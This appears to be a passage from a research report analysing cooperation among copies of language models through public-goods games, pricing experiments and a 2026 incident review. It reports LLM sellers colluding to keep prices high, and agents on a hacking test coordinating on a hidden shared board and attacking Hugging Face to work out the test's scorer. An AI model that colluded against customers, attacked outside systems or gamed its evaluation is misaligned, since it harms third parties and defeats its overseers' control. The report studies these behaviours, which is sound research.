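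Ten groups per condition would still distinguish these two cases, because the chance that half or more of the groups would end on the wrong side in any one experiment is less than 1 in 1,000. Real copies will follow the rule less exactly, so more groups would be prudent. In a training experiment, each training run counts as one observation, however many sessions it contains.

Locating the threshold takes far more runs than showing that one exists. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 populations at each level they tested. They kept halving the search interval until they knew, to within one percentage point, the level at which half of the populations tipped. A smaller version for the guide would run 50 groups at each of nine starting levels, 450 in total. Near the threshold, the share of groups that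 tip would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Experimenters can reduce the role of luck by drawing groups of five from a pool of 100 copies and reshuffling them every round. The share of copies that write in the first round then has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.22 in a single group of five. Reshuffling also makes it harder for copies to reward or punish particular partners. But each pool of 100 then counts as only one observation.

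The group size needed for a predictable outcome varies widely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied copies that had to agree on one of two words. In small groups, the word that took an early lead usually won, but in large groups the same word won in every run. For one model and word pair, the outcome was certain with only two copies, while for another, chance still affected the result in populations of about 10,000.

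### Raising and lowering the cost

Under bistability, a group's behaviour depends on its past as well as its current payoff, which is called hysteresis. To test for it, an experimenter starts with full contribution and a cheap chapter, raises the cost slowly until contribution collapses, then lowers it until contribution returns. In the running example, full contribution is stable up to a cost of 5.06 × (1 + 4κ), and zero contribution is stable down to a cost of 1 + 4κ:

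| κ | Contribution collapses as the cost rises past | Contribution returns as the cost falls past |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 10.13 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 15.19 | 3 |

The cost at which contribution collapses and the cost at which it returns each give an estimate of κ. For example, if contribution returns at a cost of 2, κ should be 0.25, and the collapse should have come at a cost of about 10.13. If the two estimates don't match, the payoff table or the model of behaviour is wrong. With equal chapters, contribution should collapse and return at the same cost.

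In practice, chance will make both switches happen early, which narrows the gap. The experimenter must occasionally force copies to write, so that contribution can recover from zero. If the cost changes faster than the copies adapt, their lag will produce a gap even without bistability. Repeating the test more slowly should shrink a gap caused by lag much more than one caused by bistability.

Both kinds of test have worked in related systems. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) started simulated reinforcement learners from different random configurations and found a range of payoffs in which either cooperation or defection could take over. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents spread or rejected a claim. The results formed two clusters when the claim's plausibility was within a narrow range, and one cluster otherwise.

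### What imitates a tipping point

Conditional cooperators contribute when enough others do, whatever the payoff. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted three models with words such as "prosocial" or "selfish" to write strategies as computer programs. They then mixed each model's strategies in groups of 4 to 256, with 200 random draws for each mixture. In a linear public-goods game, the total payoff collapsed for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 strategies and of GPT-5.4 Mini strategies when the prosocial share fell to around 40%.

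That looks like a tipping point, which a linear payoff cannot produce. Willis and colleagues infer that the prosocial strategies generally cooperate as long as a sizeable minority of the others do. An experimenter can detect such a rule by changing the cost of a chapter. At κ = 0.25, raising it from 3 to 5 points should move the threshold from 0.21 to 0.51, whereas a rule like "contribute if a third of the others did" gives the same threshold at both costs. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested more directly by telling a copy the others' average contribution and recording how much it gave in response.

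Conformists copy the majority even when nothing is at stake. If groups also form two clusters when they choose between two equally good file formats, their clusters in the guide game may have little to do with the guide's value.

Prompts that differ between groups can produce two clusters without any tipping point, as in the company logs from step three. Mixing the same prompts within groups avoids this problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared mixed and unmixed prompts in groups of nine agents, which could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. The researchers added numbers to the prompts, either one number per group or a different number for each agent, and used exactly the same set of prompts in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents requested the most popular option almost equally often in both, but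 nine of 24 groups completed every job when the numbers were mixed within groups, and none did when each group shared a number.

A drop in cooperation at the end of a game can also look like a collapse. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave six copies of a model 40 units each and ten rounds to pay a total of 120 into a pool. Each copy could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group missed the target, every copy could lose its remaining units. Copies of Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units for nine rounds, and then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. Only 2% of the groups reached the target, although all of them would have reached it by repeating their previous move. Teo found no last-round drop among copies of the older Qwen 2.5. It is safest to hide the number of rounds and to measure the outcome well before the end.

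### Conventions and committed minorities

The best-established tipping points among copies of a model concern conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired copies within groups, usually of 24. Each copy named one of two letters and remembered its last few interactions. Both copies gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. After a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added a committed minority that always named the other.

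The whole group switched letters once the committed minority exceeded a critical size, while a smaller minority left the group in a mixed state. The critical size ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had started with. Copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed minority.

These experiments show that groups of copies can tip, but they cannot measure κ, because both players in a pair always gain or lose the same amount. Giving weight to the partner's score therefore multiplies the gain from switching by 1 + κ without moving the tipping point. A critical mass also differs from a helping threshold, because committed agents never change, while the copies in a group that starts at 0.6 can all stop helping.

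The method would still work for the guide. If two of the five copies always write and κ = 0.25, each of the others has an inclusive gain of 0.5 points from joining, so all five should end up writing. At κ = 0, each would lose 1.75 points by joining, and the fifth copy would join only if the other four were committed to writing. A test with two or three committed writers therefore distinguishes the two values of κ with no need to set a starting probability.

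The threshold also depends on who meets whom. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents, with behaviour extracted from language models, on a network where a few hubs had many connections. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were a random sample and 35% when they had few connections. The formula for the threshold treats all five copies alike, so it will be wrong if most of them read only one copy's chapters.

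Experiments with people suggest that tipping points are predictable in principle. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in 2021 showed that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point.

### Games with a threshold payoff

The game used by Huynh and colleagues is closer to the guide, because contributing is costly and the benefit arrives all at once. Paying nothing is always an equilibrium. If the chance of losing everything after missing the target is at least one half, there are also equilibria in which the group pays exactly 120. The payoffs therefore allow two stable outcomes. The researchers varied the risk from 0 to 100%:

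| Model | Average paid per copy at zero risk (of 40) | Groups that reached the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

At zero risk, paying into the pool helps nobody, so no value of κ can explain why four of the five models did it. They also paid about the same at a risk of 10% as at 90%, except for Grok, whose payments varied between versions of the prompt. The copies seem to have paid roughly an equal share of the target, 20 units each, by default. When the prompt said that only the copy's own final payoff mattered, Luna paid 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, but the other models still did not respond much to the risk.

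Huynh and colleagues also grouped one copy with five scripted partners that never contributed, which is like starting a group near zero contribution. Claude, Gemini and Luna contributed 8 to 14 units before they could see from the record that the target was out of reach, and then almost stopped. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. High contribution in a group of identical copies is therefore weak evidence of a high κ, because a fixed habit of contributing produces the same result.

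Selection between models in the same game matched the theory more closely. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its groupmates. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Huynh and colleagues do not calculate κ, but the formula for scoring copies against each other gives −1/5 for the population of six and −1/29 for the population of 30.

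Willis and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 512 users who imitate more successful peers. In the linear game, the share of prosocial prompts settled at 40% in groups of four and 11% in groups of 64. They attribute the difference to competition between groups, since a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. A simpler cause may also contribute, which is that contributors lose almost twice as much in the larger group. They give up 1 unit and get back 0.5 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

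None of these studies varied both relatedness and payoff curvature in one public-goods game. Willis and colleagues came closest. They used linear and threshold payoffs and a full range of starting mixtures, but did not vary how strongly similar agents were grouped. Kundu and colleagues varied a stated similarity score in linear games and in a stag hunt, but not the number of players already cooperating. The four rows of predictions for equal chapters and the running example therefore remain untested in language models.

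### Groups that never get started

Many groups of copies begin with so little cooperation that a tipping point would never appear without outside help. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four one-shot social dilemmas, including a three-player public-goods game. All the models defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned before answering. If copies treated the guide the same way, their cooperation would start near zero and stay there at any κ below 0.75.

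Tewolde and colleagues also tested four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Contracts and a mediator that chooses for the players worked best. Repeated play helped, but much less when partners changed. Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In the running example, if every copy agreed to give 0.75 points to any other copy that writes a chapter, the first writer would break even and each later writer would gain, so the threshold would disappear even at κ = 0.

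Older reasoning models failed to cooperate even when they played repeatedly and could punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Agents could join an institution whose members could reward and punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

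A researcher could easily mistake free-riding for bistability in the results for o1-preview. The model contributed at least 15 tokens 44% of the time and at most 5 tokens 51% of the time. These individual contributions could come from some groups that cooperated and others that collapsed, or from groups in which about half the members exploited the rest. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires the average contribution for each group.

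Copies may fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies needed information from each other to complete tasks, and all were prompted to maximise the group's revenue. A copy lost nothing by sending information, so any positive κ should have been enough to make it share. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as they would have with perfect cooperation, copies of o3-mini 50% and copies of o3 only 17%.

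To find out why, the researchers automated one half of each exchange. With automated answers, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. With automated requests, which o3 had to answer, it reached 15%. A small bonus for sharing raised the performance of models that withheld information. In the theory's terms, these copies behaved as if κ were zero or negative, despite an instruction that should have made it 1. The automation may also have affected the results, since o3-mini did much worse with automated requests (17%) than without them.

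### Teams that do worse than one agent

On practical tasks, a group of copies can do worse than a single copy even when their scores don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch nearly all cases and also keep costs low. It could not do both, so the models had to choose a balance. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent.

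Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to 4. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

Checking the finished program resembles a volunteer's dilemma, since one thorough check is enough. If agents chose independently under the payoffs from *M3-BENCH*, nobody would volunteer in 29% of groups at κ = 0, 12% at κ = 0.25 and 4% at κ = 1. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

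In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users a separate agent and made the agents share limited resources. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent serving everyone. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the percentage of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

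That means the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet and rose from 3.3 to 4 for Sol. A volunteer's dilemma also predicts that the number of volunteers will stay nearly constant as a group grows. However, the larger teams faced different scenarios. This also was not simple free-riding, because an agent that did nothing neglected its own user's jobs too.

A low weight on the other users' interests may not have been the main problem either. In another environment, agents had to merge code changes before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, but 97% when a lead announced which change to drop and every agent knew the order of priority. Teams did about as well without a lead when every agent knew the order.

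## Collusion between sellers that run the same model

Copies of one model that set prices for competing sellers can help each other by keeping prices high. This cooperation is collusion because customers pay more, whereas copies that write a shared guide help the company that deployed them. If relatedness explains the collusion, prices should be higher when sellers run the same model, and replacing some of the copies with other models should lower them.

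### A cartel as a public-goods game

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Most customers choose the cheapest product, some prefer a particular seller, and some buy nothing if prices are high. Sellers that each maximise their own profit in a single round charge 1.33, the competitive price. Their total profit is highest at 2.05, the monopoly price.

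Suppose each seller can only hold its price at 2.05 or cut it to 1.33. Holding is the contribution, and it costs the seller the customers who leave for cheaper rivals. Lee's demand formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

| Other sellers that hold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if this seller holds | 1.89 | 2.70 | 4.76 | 20.11 |
| Profit if it cuts | 8.11 | 10.56 | 15.13 | 26.68 |
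| Direct gain from holding | −6.22 | −7.86 | −10.37 | −6.57 |
| Indirect gain (to the other three) | 7.35 | 9.96 | 15.67 | 46.03 |
| Inclusive gain at κ = 0.5 | −2.55 | −2.88 | −2.53 | 16.45 |

The last seller to hold its price adds six times as much to the others' profits as the first, because a seller that cuts to 1.33 while the other three hold attracts about 80% of all potential customers. If all four hold instead of cutting, together they gain 48 and their customers lose about 66.

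The formula for z* from step two does not apply here because the cost of holding varies, but the signs of the inclusive gains still show the outcome. When κ is below about 0.14, the gains are all negative and every seller cuts. When κ is above about 0.85, the gains are all positive and every seller holds. Between those values the gains change sign once, so the cartel is bistable, with a threshold holding probability of 0.82 at κ = 0.25, 0.52 at κ = 0.5 and 0.23 at κ = 0.75.

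This tipping point exists only because the sellers have two prices to choose from. If they can change their prices in small steps, the price moves to a single level from any common starting point:

p = 1 + 0.25 / [1 − (1 + 3κ)q]

Here q is the share of potential customers that each seller serves at price p. The price is 1.33 at κ = 0, 1.44 at 0.25, 1.61 at 0.5, 1.86 at 0.75 and 2.05 at 1. A seller that raises its price slightly loses few customers, but one that jumps to 2.05 on its own loses nearly all of them. So relatedness predicts that the price rises gradually with κ and does not exceed 2.05 for any κ up to 1.

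### High prices without relatedness

Economists have an older explanation, in which sellers care only about their own profits but meet repeatedly and so can punish a price cut. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If the players care enough about the future, neither gains by defecting first.

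Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, calculate how much they must care. A seller must value a unit of profit in the next round at no less than this fraction of a unit now:

(profit from cutting − profit from holding) / (profit from cutting − profit when all cut)

For the four sellers above, that is (26.68 − 20.11) / (26.68 − 8.11), or about 0.35. It rises to about 0.56 if a seller can choose its most profitable undercut, a price of about 1.60. It also rises if rivals may fail to notice a cut, reaching 0.52 with two prices and a 50% chance of detection.

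Finding two stable outcomes would not show which explanation is right, because in a repeated game it is also stable for every seller to cut. Other observations can separate the two:

| Change to the experiment | If sellers give weight to copies' profits | If sellers fear punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Play only one round | Price stays high | Price falls |
| Tell sellers to ignore future profits | Price stays high | Price falls |
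| Hide rivals' prices | Price stays high | Price falls |
| Say that the rivals are different models | Price falls | Price stays high |
| Force one seller to cut for one round | Prices recover when the cut ends | Prices stay low for a while afterwards |

The fourth row assumes that κ comes from the copies' reasoning about each other. If training produced κ instead, a copy might give the same weight to any rival.

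### What copies charge

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began this line of experiments by having two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy could see past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Copies whose prompt mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. Copies whose prompt instead repeated the goal of long-run profit charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79.

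The prompts did not identify the rival as a program, let alone a copy. A model can therefore set high prices without being told that its rival reasons as it does, which counts against an explanation based on the similarity score b.

Fish and colleagues found some evidence that the prospect of punishment affects the copies' prices. When they replaced a copy's written plan in early rounds with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the copy's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. A plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by about the same amount. Copies also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and this response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices.

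Keppo and colleagues tested more directly whether valuing future profits affects prices, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Copies told to value future profits highly settled at a price of 1.80, while copies told to value only immediate profit settled at 1.47. The two-seller version of the price formula above would give a κ of about 0.68 for the first pair and 0 for the second, although all four sellers had identical weights. When the model was given the demand formula and played only one round, its prices were also within 5% of the competitive level, though this was mainly a check that it could solve the problem.

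When one seller could no longer see its rival's prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58, as the punishment account predicts. Neither copy's instructions about profit had changed, so any concern for the other's profit should have remained.

A weaker instruction about the future had no such effect. Fish and colleagues told copies of GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69. The copies wrote about price wars more often than before. The unchanged price is only weak evidence against punishment as the explanation for high prices, since a seller can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to avoid a price war.

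Varying the number of sellers also tests the formula. With κ fixed at 0.68, it predicts a price of about 1.80 for any number of sellers from two to five. Keppo and colleagues measured 1.80 with two copies, 2.00 with three and 1.63 with four. With five copies, prices never settled, and the lowest averaged 1.51 at the end. Punishment explains the lower prices with four and five copies better than the formula does, because collusion is generally harder to sustain among more sellers. But it does not obviously explain why three copies reached the full monopoly price for their market when two did not.

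Some results fit neither account. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31 in Keppo and colleagues' market, so far above the monopoly price that they would have earned more by charging less. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered their price to 1.04, barely above cost. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, however, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it there, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

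Copies can also collude as buyers. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value and left no profit. Copies earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. If both copies had bid almost nothing, each would have earned about half the item's value, so even the copies that earned 11.5% fell far short of full collusion.

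### What happens after a price cut

Lee cites experiments in which older pricing programs called Q-learners, which learn by trial and error, punished a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices and later returned to the high price. The language models in Lee's market mostly did not punish price cuts. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In the first 30 rounds, both did so about half the time.

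The sellers chose these price cuts themselves, so they are a weaker test than forced cuts. Still, rivals retaliated so rarely that the threat of retaliation should not deter a selfish seller for long. If one seller had cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05, its profit would have risen from 20 to 34 per 100 potential customers.

Inertia explains the settled phase better than punishment or relatedness does. After round 30, Gemini sellers changed their price in 8% of rounds and Claude sellers in 3%. A seller that rarely tries a new price does not find out that undercutting is profitable. Fear of a price war may still have influenced the sellers earlier, when they were choosing a price to settle on.

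In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, all four sellers opened at the same price, 3.00, and never changed it. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes the sellers described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

### Replacing some of the copies

Lee took the cheapest model from each of four developers and compared markets of four copies of one model with markets that mixed models. Each combination ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and the sellers could not communicate. On the profit index below, 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The index can be negative when prices are very low or very high.

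| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Markets that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
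| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

If copies gave full weight to each other's profits and none to those of other models, four copies of one model would charge 2.05. Two pairs of copies would charge about 1.49, because each seller would have only one copy among its three rivals. Four different models would charge 1.33. The profit index would be 1, 0.30 and 0 in these three cases, respectively.

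The mixed pairs do not follow that pattern. Gemini and Claude together had an index of 0.92, higher than either had in a market of its own copies. In markets without a GPT seller, the index averaged 0.58 with one model and 0.66 with two. Across all markets, it averaged 0.40 with one model and 0.31 with two, a difference that could easily be chance.

Markets with one seller of each model matched the prediction, with an index of 0.02. But they also contained GPT, whose sellers kept adjusting their prices towards their rivals', so the markets rarely settled. Lee did not test a market of three or more models without GPT, so it is unclear whether the lack of copies or the presence of GPT lowered profits. The evidence on individual mixtures is also weak, because after correcting for seven comparisons, Lee's main test found no mixed market clearly different from the average of the same models' own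 markets.

Other comparisons also found little effect from mixing language models. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of copies, according to Lee's summary. Keppo and colleagues replaced one of their 32-billion-parameter sellers with a 14-billion-parameter model, and the price barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.78. The larger model set a steady price early and the smaller one gradually followed, although prices took more than twice as long to stabilize.

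Including a seller that was not a language model made more difference. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a Q-learner, prices never settled. The final price was 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The language model kept trying to hold a stable price, but the Q-learner did not respond.

Which model the sellers use seems to matter more than whether they all use the same one. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds. Smaller open models mostly charged less than the competitive price, and under one prompt copies of Llama 3.1 8B sold below cost for most of the experiment. If κ is 1 for all identical copies, it cannot explain why pricing varied so much between models.

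### Why different models may still behave alike

Sellers that cannot communicate have to find a common high price before they can hold it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this kind of matching with 16 language models and 301 people. They asked open questions, such as naming a city or a positive number, and rewarded either any valid answer, an answer that matched a partner's or one that differed from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

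| Pair | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Rewarding models for matching each other raised agreement by 14 points among copies and 16 points among different models. Copies match more often mainly because they tend to give the same answers even without the reward.

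The reward may have had a larger effect than these figures show, because only the prompts with a reward for matching or differing asked models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that request to the first prompt, agreement fell to 45% among copies and 26% among different models. Compared with that baseline, the reward added about 26 points for both kinds of pair, so copies still responded to it no more strongly than different models did.

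Telling models that their partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when they were rewarded for matching, and lowered it by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing. The models mentioned the copy much more often in their written reasoning, but their answers hardly changed.

In a population with equal numbers of the 16 models, copies agree at a rate of Q = 0.58 and random pairs at Q̄ = 0.36 when any answer will do. If we treat the answer as the trait, the relatedness formula from the start of this report gives r = (0.58 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.34. This is far below 1 because different models already agree so often. Here r measures similarity of answers, not willingness to give up profit, since the models gave up nothing by matching.

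Different models also share pricing habits. In Lee's experiment, a Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and a Claude seller at 2.50. Both opening prices were above the monopoly price, so prices in a mixed market of the two started high and would stay high if they stopped falling early enough. When a different model with similar habits replaces a copy, most of what keeps prices high remains.

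Some cartels divide up a market instead, with each seller leaving certain products to the others. That requires sellers to make different choices, and copies are worse at this than different models. Replacing a copy with a different model could therefore make this kind of collusion easier.

### Who profits from a mixed cartel

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave Gemini a profit index of 0.59 and DeepSeek 0.87. In terms of the public-goods game, Gemini contributed more by holding the higher price, and DeepSeek benefited. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, giving copies of one model different prompts had a similar effect. When a copy with the prompt that favoured high prices competed against a copy with the other prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the rival charged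 less and earned more.

Mixing models could therefore lower prices later if sellers switch to whichever model earns more than its rivals. Gemini sellers would have a reason to switch to DeepSeek, and markets of four DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of only 0.24. But a software vendor that supplied all four sellers and compared total profits would have a reason to keep at least some of them on Gemini.

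## The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In the experiments and markets described so far, researchers put the copies together and set their payoffs. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found each other on their own, although the company had intended each to work alone. Some risked their own score to produce information for the rest. Going through the four steps in turn helps separate behaviour that requires a positive κ from behaviour that selfish agents would also have shown.

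### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the named flaw could not lead to the string.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and agents began using that location as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and the board's contents. By July 13, about 1,200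 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some of the research relied on what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, in which an agent tried something that could ruin its own task so that others could learn from the result. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) lists the recruitment under the heading "They sacrificed their own".

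The evidence on motives calls for some caution because Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part, do most of the reading. They warn that Sol may have made the agents' reasoning look more charitable, or their coordination more impressive, than it was.

### What the agents stood to gain and lose

Sharing a finding and running a self-risking experiment have different payoffs, so each needs its own table.

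Sharing a finding used a little of an agent's budget and could benefit everyone on the board, including that agent. A general way to pass impossible tasks would have helped hundreds of agents, and one agent using it would not have made it less useful to the others. Findings also built on each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the board made agents more capable by letting them use methods that others had posted. This suggests positive synergy, at least until someone found a general solution. An agent with an impossible task also had few better uses for its budget. Even at κ = 0, it could gain by sharing if this brought a solution closer before its own run ended.

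A self-risking experiment benefited only the others if it ended the agent's run, much as only the surviving *Salmonella* cells benefit when some cells burst. Suppose an experiment costs an agent a chance q of passing its own task, and raises the chance of passing by p for each of N other agents. Its inclusive gain is −q + κNp, so it is worth running if κ is greater than q/(Np). With 500 other agents, κ must exceed these values:

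| Agent's own chance of passing (q) | Others gain 1 percentage point each | Others gain 0.1 points each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A sacrifice for a large group is weak evidence of a high κ, as these invented numbers illustrate. A chapter of the guide helps four other copies, while a successful experiment might have helped hundreds, so an agent that weighted each of the others a hundredth as much as itself could still have volunteered.

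For many agents, q was probably very low. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. At most about 15 of the other 700 tasks were therefore discussed. Many agents also expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen an answer obtained by cheating.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the answers they already had would have passed. An agent that ruined its run may therefore have given up a passing score to get information that nobody needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this work did not improve the agents' scores. If OpenAI had used those scores to choose between models, selection would have worked against self-risking experiments at any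 κ, because the benefit to others was zero. A table that explains the agents' choices should still use the payoffs they believed in, because they reasoned from those.

### How closely related the agents were

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents met at random on the board, two that met would have run the same model about 90% of the time. Their relatedness, r, would be 0 relative to the agents on the board, because any random pair there matches equally often, but close to 1 relative to all the AI models in use anywhere. Neither value predicts what the agents did, because no process was selecting among models while the agents ran.

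Some agents were more closely related than copies usually are, because OpenAI had launched several attempts at the same task. These agents called each other "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a duplicate with a much larger budget, and that duplicate became the main coordinator. This looks like help for a very close relative, but a selfish agent might have done the same in the hope of getting a solution in return, since the founder's budget was running down and the duplicate was working on the same task.

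Comparing duplicates with other pairs could help separate these reasons. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together on the largest projects, so agents did not have to be duplicates to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues do not report whether agents helped duplicates more than others, or whether agents running the internal model helped each other more than they helped Sol. They describe teams that formed around tasks, and many agents named themselves after their task.

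Having the same weights may also have helped agents understand each other. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense out of context, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Like other gains from mutual understanding, this would raise β, not κ.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym as a test, so the scores did not change any weights. The agents' behaviour came from their reasoning during the runs and from their earlier training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other abilities.

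In OpenAI's official setup, a model can launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange messages with them through a tool. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool left notes in shared places and other agents used the notes to collaborate. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI writes, "We believe that this behavior started due to generalization from multi-agent training."

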